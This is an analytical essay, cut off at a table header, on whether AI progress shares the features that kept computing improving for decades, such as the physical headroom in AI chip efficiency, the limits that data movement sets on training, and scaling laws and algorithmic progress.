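# Does modern AI share the features that kept computing improving for decades?

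## What sustained computing's improvement, and what it means to test AI against it

Computer chips improved exponentially for more than half a century. The number of components on a chip doubled about every two years, and for most of that time each component also became cheaper. Aircraft speed and nuclear power also improved quickly in the middle of the twentieth century, and many people expected them to continue improving. But airliners stopped getting faster around 1960, and reactors in many countries became more expensive to build. Artificial intelligence (AI) is now improving fast. Whether it can keep improving for decades depends partly on whether it shares the features that kept chips improving.

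Forecasters tend to extend the fastest trends of their own time. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American research organisation, published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, reports that a panel of eight experts later judged about 45% of the forecasts accurate, although Kahn and Wiener had probably expected 90 to 95% of them to come true. The panel rated the business use of computers among the four best forecasts, and the use of nuclear explosives for mining and excavation among the four worst. Albright, who ran the exercise, found in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002) that the forecasts about computers and communication were about 80% correct, against fewer than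 half overall. John Kay, also discussing Kahn and Wiener, argues in *The future is not what it used to be* (1998) that extending the trends of 1966 would have greatly overestimated progress in materials, transport and drugs, and underestimated it only in electronics.

People inside the electronics industry also underestimated how far costs would fall. Around 1960, Western Electric, a large American manufacturer, estimated that a transistor (the tiny switch from which chips are built) might eventually cost about 60 cents to make. When Moore (2003) recalled that estimate in *Keynote Transcript*, the average transistor sold for about 0.2 millionths of a dollar.

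Aircraft speed, by contrast, rose quickly for decades and then almost stopped rising. IEEE Spectrum's *Moore’s Curse* traces intercontinental travel from ocean liners at about 35 kilometres per hour in 1900 to the Boeing 707 at 885 in 1958, a gain of 5.6% a year. The Boeing 787 cruises only a few percent faster than the 707, whereas growth at the earlier rate would have had passengers crossing oceans at more than 20,000 kilometres per hour by 2016.

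The speed curve in 1958 showed no sign of the coming stall. Exponential growth alone doesn't identify a technology as the next computing either, because it is common. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) reviews evidence that most technologies improve exponentially over the long run, though at very different rates. Basnet and Magee (2016), in *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory*, put the range at 3 to 65% a year. A forecaster therefore has to look at what is producing the curve.

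### How chips improved, and where they slowed

Gordon Moore, the research director of Fairchild Semiconductor and later a co-founder of Intel, began his argument with manufacturing cost. A chip, or integrated circuit, holds many transistors and other components on one piece of silicon. Adding components spreads the cost of the silicon and its package more thinly, but adding too many makes a defect somewhere on the chip more likely, so the factory throws more chips away. The cost per component is lowest at some number in between. Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, put that number at 50 and observed that it was doubling roughly every year. He expected it to reach 65,000 by 1975.

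The forecast held. Ten years later, Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, attributed the roughly 65,000-fold growth since 1959 to three causes. Larger chips accounted for a factor of about 20 and finer lines for a factor of about 32. The remaining factor of about 100 came from wasting less of the chip's surface, which he called "circuit and device cleverness". Reducing waste further could add perhaps another factor of four, but line widths were still far from any physical limit. He concluded that doubling would slow to once every two years by the end of the decade. Moore (2006), in *Moore’s Law at 40*, later admitted that the slowdown came at once, because the memory chips he had expected to keep up the old pace for five more years lost data when radiation struck them.

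Moore's law, as used here, is the observation that the number of components on a chip at the lowest cost per component doubles at a steady pace, about every two years after 1975. Moore's 1975 revision is a good model for how to forecast, because he got the new rate right by asking how much more each cause of the growth could contribute.

More components would have been useless if the chip had overheated. Dennard scaling prevented this. Under this rule, which Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM set out in 1974, smaller transistors run faster while power per unit of chip area stays constant. *Measuring Moore's Law* (Flamm, 2020) calculates that a transistor 30% shorter in each direction takes up half the area and draws half the power. It also switches with 30% less delay, so the chip can run about 40% faster. Twice as many transistors can therefore fit in the same space without producing more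 heat. Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) calls the rule necessary for Moore's law but not sufficient. That seems right, because the rule removed the obstacle of overheating but someone still had to pay for the factories.

Dennard scaling broke down in the mid-2000s. Running processors at higher speeds took disproportionately more power, and ordinary cooling could no longer remove the heat. Chip makers held the speed roughly constant and put several processors, called cores, on each chip. Extra cores help only when programmers can divide the work among them. Flamm finds that Intel's desktop processors improved on a standard test of integer arithmetic by about 58% a year from 1995 to 2000, by about a third a year until 2004, and by 17% a year from 2005 to 2016.

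The cost per transistor kept falling for a little longer. Processing a given area of silicon cost about the same from one decade to the next, while each new generation of manufacturing halved the area of a transistor. That makes transistors 21% cheaper each year if a new generation arrives every three years, and almost 30% cheaper if one arrives every two years, as happened from the mid-1990s. Around 2012 this pattern ended for much of the industry. Tom's Hardware's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make* reports an analysis by Milind Shah of Google in which the cost per transistor has stayed flat since the generation that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC began mass-producing in 2012. Creative Strategies' *Foundry Economics in the AI Age* finds that the cost is now rising at TSMC's newest generations. Intel, however, published figures showing its own cost per transistor still falling by 22%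 a year between 2012 and 2014. Flamm weighed Intel's case against prices across the industry and concluded that the declines had slowed greatly.

Even the doubling of density has slowed markedly since 2020, according to Soft Machines' *Moore's Law, past and future*, which tracks the smallest area a transistor can occupy. Because several of the trends behind computing's success have ended or slowed, a comparison with AI depends on which decades of computing are used. The relevant decades here are the 1960s to the mid-2000s, when chips became denser, faster and cheaper together.

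### Five features and the loop between them

Accounts of computing's decades of improvement usually credit some mix of five features, each of which can be put as a yes-or-no question.

1. Is there physical headroom, meaning a large distance between present performance and the best that physics or theory allows? In chips there was, so money spent on the next generation reliably bought smaller transistors.
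2. Do unit costs fall? Smaller transistors were cheaper transistors, and cheaper chips brought in buyers who could not have afforded the previous ones.
3. Is demand elastic, so that a 1% fall in price raises the quantity bought by more than 1%? It was, so the industry's revenue grew while its prices collapsed, and the revenue paid for the next factory.
4. Is the design modular, with parts that engineers can replace separately because they meet at fixed interfaces? A faster processor ran the software that customers already owned, so a gain in one part reached them without a redesign of everything else.
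5. Do firms share a roadmap? A common timetable told the makers of lenses, materials and machines what the next factory would need and when, so no single missing part held it up.

Moore's 2003 figures indicate how strong the loop was. Over about 35 years, the average price of a transistor fell from roughly a dollar to 0.2 millionths of a dollar, a factor of 5 million. If shipments had grown by the same factor, revenue would not have changed. They grew 300 million-fold, and the industry's revenue rose about 80-fold. Moore credited a unique technology and a "fantastically elastic market". Flamm adds a second, smaller loop inside the first. The chip industry's biggest customer was the computer industry, and cheaper computers lowered the cost of designing and modeling the next chips.

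The loop can also run backwards, and *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* argues that it has been doing so for general-purpose processors. When chips improve more slowly, customers have less reason to replace their machines. Americans kept a smartphone for 23 months on average in 2014 and 31 months in 2018. Slower sales leave less money for increasingly expensive factories, which slows chip improvement further. By the paper's figures, performance per dollar improved by 48% a year at the peak and by 8% a year from 2008 to 2013. Over ten years, the first rate would give a 50-fold gain and the second a doubling.

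This is why counting how many of the five features AI has would be a poor test. Four strong features do not make up for the lack of a fifth if that lack cuts off the money.

### What counts as progress in AI

Measuring any of this in AI requires some terms. The leading AI systems are models, programs whose behaviour comes from very large sets of numbers called parameters. Training builds a model by adjusting its parameters to fit data, and inference runs the finished model to answer requests. Models read and write text in tokens, which are fragments of text, often a short word or a piece of a longer one, and developers usually bill by the token. A FLOP, the basic unit of arithmetic work in AI, is one floating-point operation, such as an addition or multiplication. Compute is the total number of FLOP used to train or run a model. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given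 date. Many of the quantities involved change so much that it is easier to count in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.

"AI progress" can refer to progress in any of three layers. The bottom layer is the chips, where progress means more arithmetic per dollar. The middle layer is the algorithms, where progress means that better methods or better data let a developer get the same result with less compute. The top layer is the finished models, which customers see and pay for. Gains in the two lower layers multiply. If new chips deliver twice the arithmetic per dollar and a new method needs half the arithmetic, the same result costs a quarter as much.

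Models can also get better because their developers spend more. A company that buys ten times as many chips can train a stronger model without any improvement in chips or algorithms. Soft Machines points out that buying more chips adds computing power linearly, whereas shrinking transistors multiplied it. A trend line for the best models combines the gains from spending with those from better chips and algorithms, and the gains from spending continue only as long as someone is willing to keep raising the budget.

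People use two different measures of AI's cost. Price at fixed capability is the lowest price of reaching a given score on a given test. Frontier cost is the cost of training or running the best model available at the time. The two can move in opposite directions, because a developer can sell last year's best performance at a fraction of the old price while spending more than ever on the next model. The same happened with chips. *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* reports that the investment needed for a leading factory rose by 11% a year over 25 years, during most of which transistors kept getting cheaper. As a result, it reports, the number of companies with a leading-edge factory fell from 25 in 2002 and 2003 to four by the middle of the next decade. Claims that AI is getting cheaper and that it is getting more expensive may therefore both be true, the first bearing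 on who can use the technology and the second on who can still afford to advance it.

AI is also not an independent case, because it runs on chips and part of its improvement is therefore computing's improvement. Decades of cheaper arithmetic made today's models affordable, and the slowdown in chip improvement now affects AI too. Moving to specialised hardware has partly offset this slowdown. Graphics processors, which perform many simple calculations at once, suit AI far better than general-purpose processors do; Nvidia, their leading maker, estimated in 2017 that one image-recognition model ran more than 35 times faster on them. Soft Machines notes that only a fraction of the improvement in Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, came from Moore's law, and that much of the rest came from more efficient ways of representing numbers.

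Computing's improvement now also depends on AI. In the 1980s and 1990s, the supply of computing power grew exponentially and people looked for ways to use it. With AI, as Soft Machines observes, demand is growing exponentially and supply may not keep up. Creative Strategies argues that a new generation of chips no longer brings automatic savings, so the value of the work the chips will do has to justify them. Much of that work is now AI. If AI revenue disappointed, chip makers would have less reason to build the next generation, and progress in both computing and AI could slow.

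### How much the comparison can prove

The obvious objection to the five features is that people picked them after they knew which technology had kept improving. With three cases, many other lists would also separate chips from jets and reactors. Only chips fit in an envelope, for example. Nobody thinks this explains Moore's law, but we cannot rule it out from the three cases alone. The five features are more plausible because each has a mechanism by which it helped bring about the next generation of chips.

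The link between growing demand and falling cost may be weaker than it looks. Wright's law, a rival to Moore's law, says that each doubling of the total number of units ever made cuts the cost by a fixed percentage. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* notes that the two laws are mathematically equivalent as long as total production grows exponentially. Transistor output did grow that way, by about 80% a year on Moore's estimate. We therefore cannot tell from the cost record alone whether growing sales drove the cost down or whether it would have fallen on roughly the same schedule anyway.

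Studying many technologies at once is a better method than studying one successful technology. Basnet and Magee do this with a model of invention in which new designs combine older ideas. In their model, how fast a technology improves depends on how strongly the parts of a device interact and how performance changes with a design dimension such as size. This supports modular design as an explanation, and it fits the history of chips, where shrinking the parts improved performance so much. The model leaves out elastic demand and shared roadmaps, so it offers no support for either. The case for those two rests mostly on the history of chips.

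With these cautions, a pass and a failure would look like this:

| Feature | Pass | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Physical headroom | At least one order of magnitude remains, and engineers have a workable route to it | Less remains, or each further step takes far more effort than the last |
| Falling unit costs | Price at fixed capability falls by at least 20 to 30% a year, as the cost of transistors did | The price levels off, or falls only because sellers accept losses |
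| Elastic demand | Customers' total spending rises as prices fall | Prices fall and customers' total spending shrinks or stalls |
| Modular design | A better chip, method or model can replace the old one while the rest stays in place | Most gains require rebuilding the whole system |
| Shared roadmap | Independent firms invest to a common timetable | Firms keep their plans apart and suppliers have to guess |

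The thresholds are partly a matter of judgement, except for the 20 to 30%, which is Flamm's estimate for transistors, and some results will fall in between. A failure should count for more than a pass. Chips had all five features for decades, while the market for AI models is only a few years old, so a pass shows that a condition holds now but is little evidence that it will hold in 2040. Even a clear failure would not necessarily end improvement, since computing kept improving at a slower rate after it lost Dennard scaling.

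A technology can also stall for other reasons when it is still physically possible to improve it a lot. Concorde flew passengers at twice the speed of sound, but airlines went back to slower aircraft because it cost too much to run. AI could likewise be limited by electricity, construction, regulation, training data or capital, even while all five features are still in place.

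## Physical room for better AI chips

Physical headroom is the easiest of the five features to quantify. For AI chips, the most useful measure is energy efficiency. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so a chip with a given cooling system can do arithmetic faster only by using less energy per operation. Engineers measure this efficiency in operations per joule, which is the same as operations per second per watt.

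### Why smaller transistors help less than they did

A transistor switches when charge flows onto or off it. The energy this takes is proportional to the transistor's capacitance (the charge it holds per volt) times the square of the voltage. While Dennard scaling held, engineers lowered the voltage as they shrank the transistor. If both size and voltage fall by 30%, the energy per switch falls to 0.7 × 0.7², or about a third of its old value, so shrinking transistors this way improved energy use along with speed and cost.

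The voltage then stopped falling, because a transistor has to turn off as well as on. Below the switching point, the current through even an ideal transistor drops only tenfold for every 60-millivolt reduction in voltage. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, cite a theoretical minimum of 36 millivolts for CMOS, the type of circuit in nearly all processors today. At that voltage, a transistor would carry only about four times as much current when on as when off, and correcting the resulting errors would probably use more energy than the low voltage saves. Chips today run at about 0.7 volts. With the voltage fixed, a 30% shrink cuts the energy per switch by only 30%, while twice as many transistors heat the same area. For much of the industry, shrinking transistors also no longer lowers costs.

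### The least energy a bit can cost

Thermodynamics puts a floor under the energy that ordinary computing needs. A bit is either 0 or 1. Erasing it sets it to 0 whatever it was before, so two possible states become one, and the bit's entropy falls by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin). Total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings have to gain at least as much, and they gain it as heat. The heat equals the temperature T times the entropy, which gives the Landauer limit:

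E = k × T × ln 2

At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, this comes to 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules per erased bit, the value that *The World Model Planning Accelerator (WMPA)* (2026) also uses.

Nvidia's H100 performs about 1.4 × 10¹² operations per joule on 16-bit numbers. Each operation therefore uses about 250 million times the Landauer limit for one bit. That ratio greatly overstates the room for improvement, because an operation erases many bits and a switch working at the limit would be too unreliable to use. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) describes limits on this scale as conceptual yardsticks far beyond current hardware.

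### A ceiling for the present kind of chip

Ho and colleagues ask the narrower question of how efficient a chip could become if it remained a conventional digital CMOS processor. They consider operations on 4-bit numbers, the shortest format in common use for AI, and add up three sources of energy use.

Storing a bit reliably takes 10 to 100 times the Landauer limit, and the paper's range for the energy used each time a transistor switches is 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules. (Its figure for the limit, 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules, leaves out the factor ln 2, but the ranges are far too wide for this to matter.) A circuit that multiplies two 4-bit numbers needs about 300 transistors. Typically about a tenth of them switch at once, so each operation takes about 30 switches. Control circuits and other overheads could raise this to 3,000. If switching were the only use of energy, a chip could therefore perform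 between 3.3 × 10¹⁴ and 1.1 × 10¹⁸ operations per joule.

The second source is the wires between transistors, which the chip has to charge and discharge to send a signal. Their energy per operation is

E = capacitance per metre × average wire length × number of wires × voltage²

The paper's ranges are 2 × 10⁻¹¹ to 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ farads per metre for capacitance, 12.5 to 190 nanometres for length, 30 to 3,000 for the number of wires, and 0.1 to 0.6 volts for voltage. The highest values give about 2 × 10¹³ operations per joule, and the lowest give about 10¹⁹.

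Leakage, the third source, is negligible. If each of an H100's 80 billion transistors leaked 10 nanoamps, as those in older designs did, the chip would lose 520 watts while idle. The fin-shaped transistors that chip makers adopted in the 2010s leak so little that the same calculation gives about a hundredth of a watt.

To account for both switching and wires, Ho and colleagues repeatedly drew random values from all the ranges. The resulting efficiency ceiling had a geometric mean of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ four-bit operations per joule, with a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 5 in either direction. A multiplier circuit grows roughly with the square of the number of bits, so the ceiling for 16-bit numbers is 16 times lower, at 2.9 × 10¹⁴, which is 207 times the efficiency of the H100. Ho and colleagues summarize the remaining room for improvement as 50 to 1,000 times.

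At the middle of each range, wires would have a third of today's capacitance per metre and a fifth of today's length, and would run at about 0.25 volts. Because wire energy depends on the square of the voltage, these changes together would improve it by a factor of about 130. But the industry's 2022 roadmap, which the paper cites, projects no fall in capacitance over 15 years, a voltage of 0.6, and a spacing between transistor gates that shrinks only from 48 to 38 nanometres by 2037. Those changes would improve wire energy by a factor of about 1.7. The known manufacturing route would therefore achieve only a small part of the improvement that physics allows.

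Wires dominate a chip's energy use because they benefit so little from shrinking. A smaller transistor takes less energy to switch, while a centimetre of wire had about the same capacitance in 2022 as in 2007. Memory access takes even more energy. In the figures Ho and colleagues collected, a 16-bit operation takes about 0.15 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) and reading a single bit from a separate memory chip takes about 5. Fetching one 16-bit number therefore takes more than 500 times as much energy as calculating with it. The gap was already wide in older chips, for which *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) quotes 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules for a 64-bit memory access, against a few for arithmetic.

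The ceiling leaves out the energy of fetching data, since it counts mainly the short wires inside the arithmetic unit. This omission hardly matters if a chip uses each number thousands of times after fetching it, but the true ceiling is lower for work with little reuse. Lee (2026) argues in *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation* that the energy of moving data could make AI's growth plateau unless designers move the computation closer to the data. Lee works for SK Hynix, which makes memory chips, but the energy figures support the concern.

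### How long the headroom lasts

Estimates of the current pace differ. Rahman (2024), in *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*, finds a doubling every two years. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, which the research institute updated in November 2026, gives both 40% a year and a doubling every 2.7 years, although the second figure works out at only 29% a year. The choice matters:

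- At 40% a year, a factor of 200 takes ln 200 / ln 1.4, or about 16 years. Counted from 2023, the headroom would run out around 2039.
- At a doubling every 2.7 years, it takes 7.6 doublings, or about 21 years, and would run out around 2044.

The uncertainty about the ceiling matters even more. Improvement would end around 2035 if there is room for only a 50-fold gain and the faster pace holds, but it could continue until about 2050 if there is room for a 1,000-fold gain and the slower pace holds.

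Rubin, Nvidia's 2026 generation, shows how much of this room the industry has already used. Nvidia lists 4 × 10¹⁵ operations per second per chip at 16 bits, 17.5 × 10¹⁵ at 8 bits and 35 × 10¹⁵ at 4 bits. *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026) reports two default power settings, 1,800 and 2,300 watts. Dividing operations per second by watts gives the efficiencies below, in trillions of operations per joule. The efficiencies at 1,800 watts are slightly too high, because a chip at that setting does not reach full speed.

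| Number format | Ceiling | H100 | Rubin | Improvement still possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 290 | 1.4 | 1.7 to 2.2 | 130 to 170 times |
| 8-bit | 1,200 | 2.8 | 7.6 to 9.7 | 120 to 150 times |
| 4-bit | 4,700 | – | 15 to 19 | 240 to 310 times |

At 8 bits, the format with the clearest progress, efficiency roughly tripled in the four years from the H100 to Rubin, which is close to the slower of the two trends. Rubin is still two orders of magnitude below the ceiling. NVIDIA's *Wide Horizons* describes a test chip that ran a language model with 4-bit arithmetic at nearly 100 trillion operations per joule, about five times Rubin's efficiency and within a factor of 50 of the ceiling.

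### Gains that chip makers cannot repeat

Past progress is a poor guide to future progress if much of it came from changes that work only once. Nvidia slides on the website of the US National Academies break down a 5,000-fold rise in the performance of a single chip over 12 years. Shorter number formats contributed a factor of 16 to 32, and more complex instructions about 12.5. Skipping zeros (sparsity) and larger chips each contributed about 2. Better manufacturing, which drove Moore's law, contributed only 2.5 to 3.

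Chip designers have nearly run out of shorter number formats. Going from 32 bits to 4 took three halvings, each of which roughly doubled a chip's speed, and two more would leave a single bit. Epoch AI judges that by 2025 developers had captured most of the easy gains, with little or no room to shrink further. Nvidia's Rubin chip shows how much recent progress has depended on shorter formats. According to Chu and colleagues, Nvidia doubled the width of its matrix circuits for 4-bit and 8-bit numbers only. Speed at 16 bits rose 1.6-fold over the previous generation, but the chip's power limit rose by at least as much, so 16-bit arithmetic became no more efficient at full power.

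Specialised circuits save energy by cutting overhead. In *Computational Challenges on the Road to AGI*, the computer architect John Hennessy of Stanford University (2026) estimates that a 16-bit multiplication uses 1.1 picojoules, while handling one instruction in a general-purpose processor uses 20 to 40 picojoules. When one instruction triggers hundreds of multiplications, handling it adds little energy to each. That leaves little overhead to cut. Control circuits take up 30% of the Intel processor core in Hennessy's comparison, but only 2% of an early Google AI chip. He concludes that the easy gains are "largely harvested".

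Larger packages add capacity without adding much efficiency. Rubin joins two pieces of silicon, each about as large as the manufacturing equipment can print. It holds 336 billion transistors, 60% more than its predecessor, but it also draws far more power.

If manufacturing were the only source of gains left, improving by a factor of 3 every 12 years would use up the 200-fold headroom in almost 60 years. This is probably too pessimistic, since designers will surely find some further savings. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) found that efficiency at a constant 32 bits, which excludes gains from shorter formats, doubled every three years. At that rate, the headroom would last about 23 years. Chips pass the test of having at least one order of magnitude of improvement left, but the evidence for a workable way to achieve it is much weaker than the evidence Moore had in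 1975.

### When moving data is the limit

A chip also has to receive data fast enough to keep its arithmetic circuits busy. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) reports that the 64-bit arithmetic speed of Nvidia's chips rose 80-fold from 2012 to 2022, while memory bandwidth, the amount of data the memory delivers per second, rose 17-fold.

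Memory bandwidth matters most in inference. A model produces its answer one token at a time, and the chip rereads the model's parameters from memory for each token. A 4-bit parameter takes half a byte and needs one multiplication and one addition, so a single user's request involves about four operations per byte. Rubin's memory delivers 19.2 trillion bytes per second, so the chip has to perform about 1,800 four-bit operations on each byte to run at full speed. That requires serving about 450 requests at once, and even this estimate ignores the separate data the chip has to keep for each user.

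Adding more memory is also getting harder. Ma and Patterson note that memory chip capacity used to quadruple every three to six years, but the latest quadrupling, from the 8-gigabit chips of 2014, will take more than ten. Chip makers have responded by designing more for memory and communication. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for arithmetic alone.

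Very large training runs are also limited by communication, because many thousands of chips have to exchange results as they work. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, modelled how large a three-month run could get. The arithmetic is like a block that developers cut into cubes, one for each chip. A chip's work grows with the volume of its cube, and the data it exchanges grows with the surface. Halving the cube's side cuts the work to an eighth but the data only to a quarter, so the more chips share a job, the larger the share of its time each one spends waiting. In the baseline case, waiting begins to waste much of the hardware's capacity above 10²⁸ FLOP.

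Latency, the delay before a result arrives, sets a harder limit. Training processes batches of tokens one after another, and each batch passes through the model's layers in order. The paper assumes 100 blocks of layers, with two multiplications per block on the forward pass and two on the backward pass, and at least 9 microseconds per multiplication. A batch then takes at least 3.6 milliseconds, however many chips the developer buys. A three-month training run therefore has time for about 2 billion batches. With 4 million tokens per batch and the usual 20 training tokens per parameter, the largest model that could be trained in that time would have about 400 trillion parameters and take about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP to train.

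Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and that the largest runs grow about fivefold a year. At that pace, runs would reach the first limit, 10²⁸ FLOP, around 2027 and the second, 10³¹, around 2031. These dates could easily be wrong by years, because small changes in the assumptions shift the limits by one or two orders of magnitude. Faster links between servers, already on sale in 2024, would move the first limit to about 10³⁰. Better links could add at most two orders of magnitude, and larger batches perhaps three, if models still learn well from them. Both limits apply to a single training run in a fixed time, and not to separate requests to a finished model, which don't have to wait for one another.

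Energy efficiency would limit training runs much later. Ho and colleagues calculate that chips at the efficiency ceiling could perform about 10³⁵ FLOP with the energy the whole world uses in a year.

### Routes past the ceiling

The limit applies only to conventional chips, and engineers know several ways around it. No leading AI chip yet uses any of them for its main arithmetic.

Reversible computing avoids erasing information, so the Landauer limit no longer applies, and its circuits recover most of the energy stored in their charge instead of losing it as heat. Keeping signals synchronized would require a substantial redesign, and Ho and colleagues describe reversible computing as very challenging in digital CMOS. As of 2026, it remains a laboratory technique.

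Analog computing represents numbers as continuous quantities, such as amounts of charge, and uses the circuit's physics to multiply them. According to *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (2026), most of the energy saving would come from needing far fewer transistors for each multiplication, and little from making the transistors more efficient. The design it discusses is still a proposal.

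Optical technology is already on the market for communication. Nvidia's Spectrum-6 network switch comes in a version that converts electrical signals into light inside the chip package, though Chu and colleagues expect the version without this feature to sell more. Converting signals inside the package saves energy when sending data between machines, but doesn't change how the chips do arithmetic.

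Stacking is the most advanced of these routes. Rubin uses stacks of up to 16 memory chips next to the processor. The next step is to put processing circuits underneath the memory, which Ma and Patterson expect to cut the power for moving data by a factor of two to three. More ambitious stacks would also raise bandwidth. The main obstacle is heat, because a stack has less surface to cool, and Ma and Patterson still present these designs as a research opportunity. Stacking would not raise the ceiling of Ho and colleagues, but it would reduce the energy used by memory, which the ceiling does not include.

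### The headroom of 1965

The efficiency of computers doubled about every 1.5 years until 2000 and every 2.7 years afterwards, according to the studies that Ho and colleagues cite. That amounts to about 32 doublings from 1965 to 2023, or a roughly 4-billion-fold gain. Multiplying this by the 200-fold improvement still possible in 2023 suggests that chips in 1965 had room to improve by almost 12 orders of magnitude, compared with about two for AI chips in 2026.

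The comparison is a little unfair to AI. Computers in 1965 used a different kind of transistor, and the industry later switched to CMOS. The 12 orders of magnitude include the gain from that switch, while the two left for AI chips exclude any gain from a similar switch in the future. But even if a new technology added another factor of 100, AI chips would have only four orders of magnitude left, a third of what chips had in 1965. Better chips could therefore support AI progress for another decade or two, but for AI to improve for as long as computing did, most of the improvement would have to come from elsewhere, especially from better algorithms.

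## Room for better algorithms, and the research effort it takes

If better chips can support AI progress for only another decade or two, a longer run depends on getting more out of each unit of compute. What developers get out of compute today follows a scaling law, an empirical formula that predicts a model's error from its size, data and compute. The error measures how badly the model predicts the next token in text it has not seen before. The usual form is

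error = floor + a / N^α + b / D^β

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Researchers choose the floor, a, b, α and β to fit the results of many training runs. The floor reflects the unpredictability of language itself, since nobody can always guess a writer's next word. The other two terms make up the reducible error, which shrinks as models and datasets grow.

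Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so a developer with 100 times more compute does best by making the model and the dataset each about ten times larger. If α and β were both 0.3, the reducible error would then fall in proportion to compute to the power of 0.15. The exponent that Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 is close to this, at 0.154, according to Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. Their own, smaller experiments gave 0.093. Halving the reducible error means multiplying compute by 2 to the power of 1/exponent:

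- With an exponent of 0.154, it takes about 90 times more compute.
- With an exponent of 0.093, it takes about 1,700 times more.

### Steady progress from exploding inputs

Under a power law like this, AI improves steadily only if compute grows exponentially. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate and with the larger exponent, the reducible error halves every 2.8 years. If compute grew only as fast as chip performance per dollar, which has risen 49% a year since 2023, the same halving would take 11 years. If compute stopped growing, only better algorithms could lower the error further.

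Moore's law also needed growing inputs, but they grew far more slowly than AI's. The cost of a leading chip factory rose by 11% a year while the number of components on a chip doubled every two years. In AI, *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that compute per dollar has grown by a factor of 1.5 a year, spending on hardware by 2.5 and algorithmic efficiency by about 3. Multiplied together, these give growth by a factor of about 11 a year. On a logarithmic scale, cheaper compute accounts for only a sixth of that growth, and higher spending for almost two fifths.

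The philosopher Toby Ord considers this a very poor trade-off. In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), he points out that in OpenAI's original scaling study, halving the error from 6 to 3 took a million times more compute. The compute required grew as the 20th power of accuracy, and computer scientists would rarely call a problem tractable if its compute requirements grew that fast. Each step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 to GPT-4 took about 70 times more compute than the last. Ord told 80,000 Hours that "probably it's game over" after another halving or two.

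Ord's million-fold figure is for the total error, which includes the floor. Gundlach and colleagues put the floor at 1.9 in their experiments. If it was similar in OpenAI's, reducing the total error from 6 to 3 cut the reducible error from 4.1 to 1.1. That is almost two halvings, each taking about 1,400 times more compute. The comparison is rough because the floor depends on the text and on how researchers divide it into tokens, but the result is close to the 1,700 above, so Ord's arithmetic seems right, at least for the smaller exponent.

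The best reply is that prediction error is a poor measure of usefulness, and Ord himself grants that real-world effects may scale much better. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, give a simple model of why. Suppose a task consists of many steps, the model gets each one right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the task. The longest task it completes at least half the time then has

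H = ln 0.5 / ln p

steps. At 99% accuracy per step, H is 69. At 99.9%, it is 693. A test of single steps would show an improvement of less than one percentage point, while a customer could hand over tasks ten times as long.

Sinha and colleagues tested this by giving models a list that matched common words to numbers and asking them to keep a running total as words came in. Most models got the first step right almost every time, and larger ones kept going for longer. Models that wrote out their reasoning lasted longest. GPT-5 completed more than 2,100 steps, and the runner-up, Claude 4 Sonnet, completed 432. Models that answered without reasoning made mistakes more often once their previous output contained mistakes, so the formula, which assumes constant accuracy, overestimates their performance.

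The power law still applies, however. When error rates are small, H is inversely proportional to the error rate, so a model has to halve its error rate to double the length of the tasks it can complete. If the error rate per step fell only as fast as prediction error, task length would double every few years, but it has grown much faster. The nonprofit METR measures task length as the time a skilled human needs for tasks that an AI model completes half the time. This time has doubled every 131 days since 2023, according to the figures used in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026). Something besides lower prediction error must have contributed, most likely reasoning and training on practical tasks.

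The Epoch Capabilities Index, a broader measure that combines the results of many tests into one score, shows a similar pattern. In Epoch AI's table of record scores, GPT-4 had 126 points in March 2023. The record rose by 6 points a year among models that answer without reasoning, and has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models.

This record does not refute Ord, because the steady rise depends on exponentially growing inputs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the index rises by about 6.5 points each time compute grows by a factor of 2.7. A rise of 14 points a year therefore takes about 8.6 times more effective compute each year (compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms), which is close to the elevenfold growth given in *From AGI to ASI*. The jump from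 6 to 14 points a year is harder to explain this way, because training compute did not start growing faster. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the switch to reasoning was worth about ten times more training compute, though it also made models much more expensive to run.

### How fast algorithms improve

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by how much less compute a newer method needs to reach the same result. One approach is to pick a level of performance, find the models that reached it with the least compute at each date, and draw a line through them. The other is to use data from many models to estimate statistically how performance varies with compute and time. Both depend on estimates of training compute that companies rarely confirm.

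| Source | Annual fall in compute needed | Uncertainty | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
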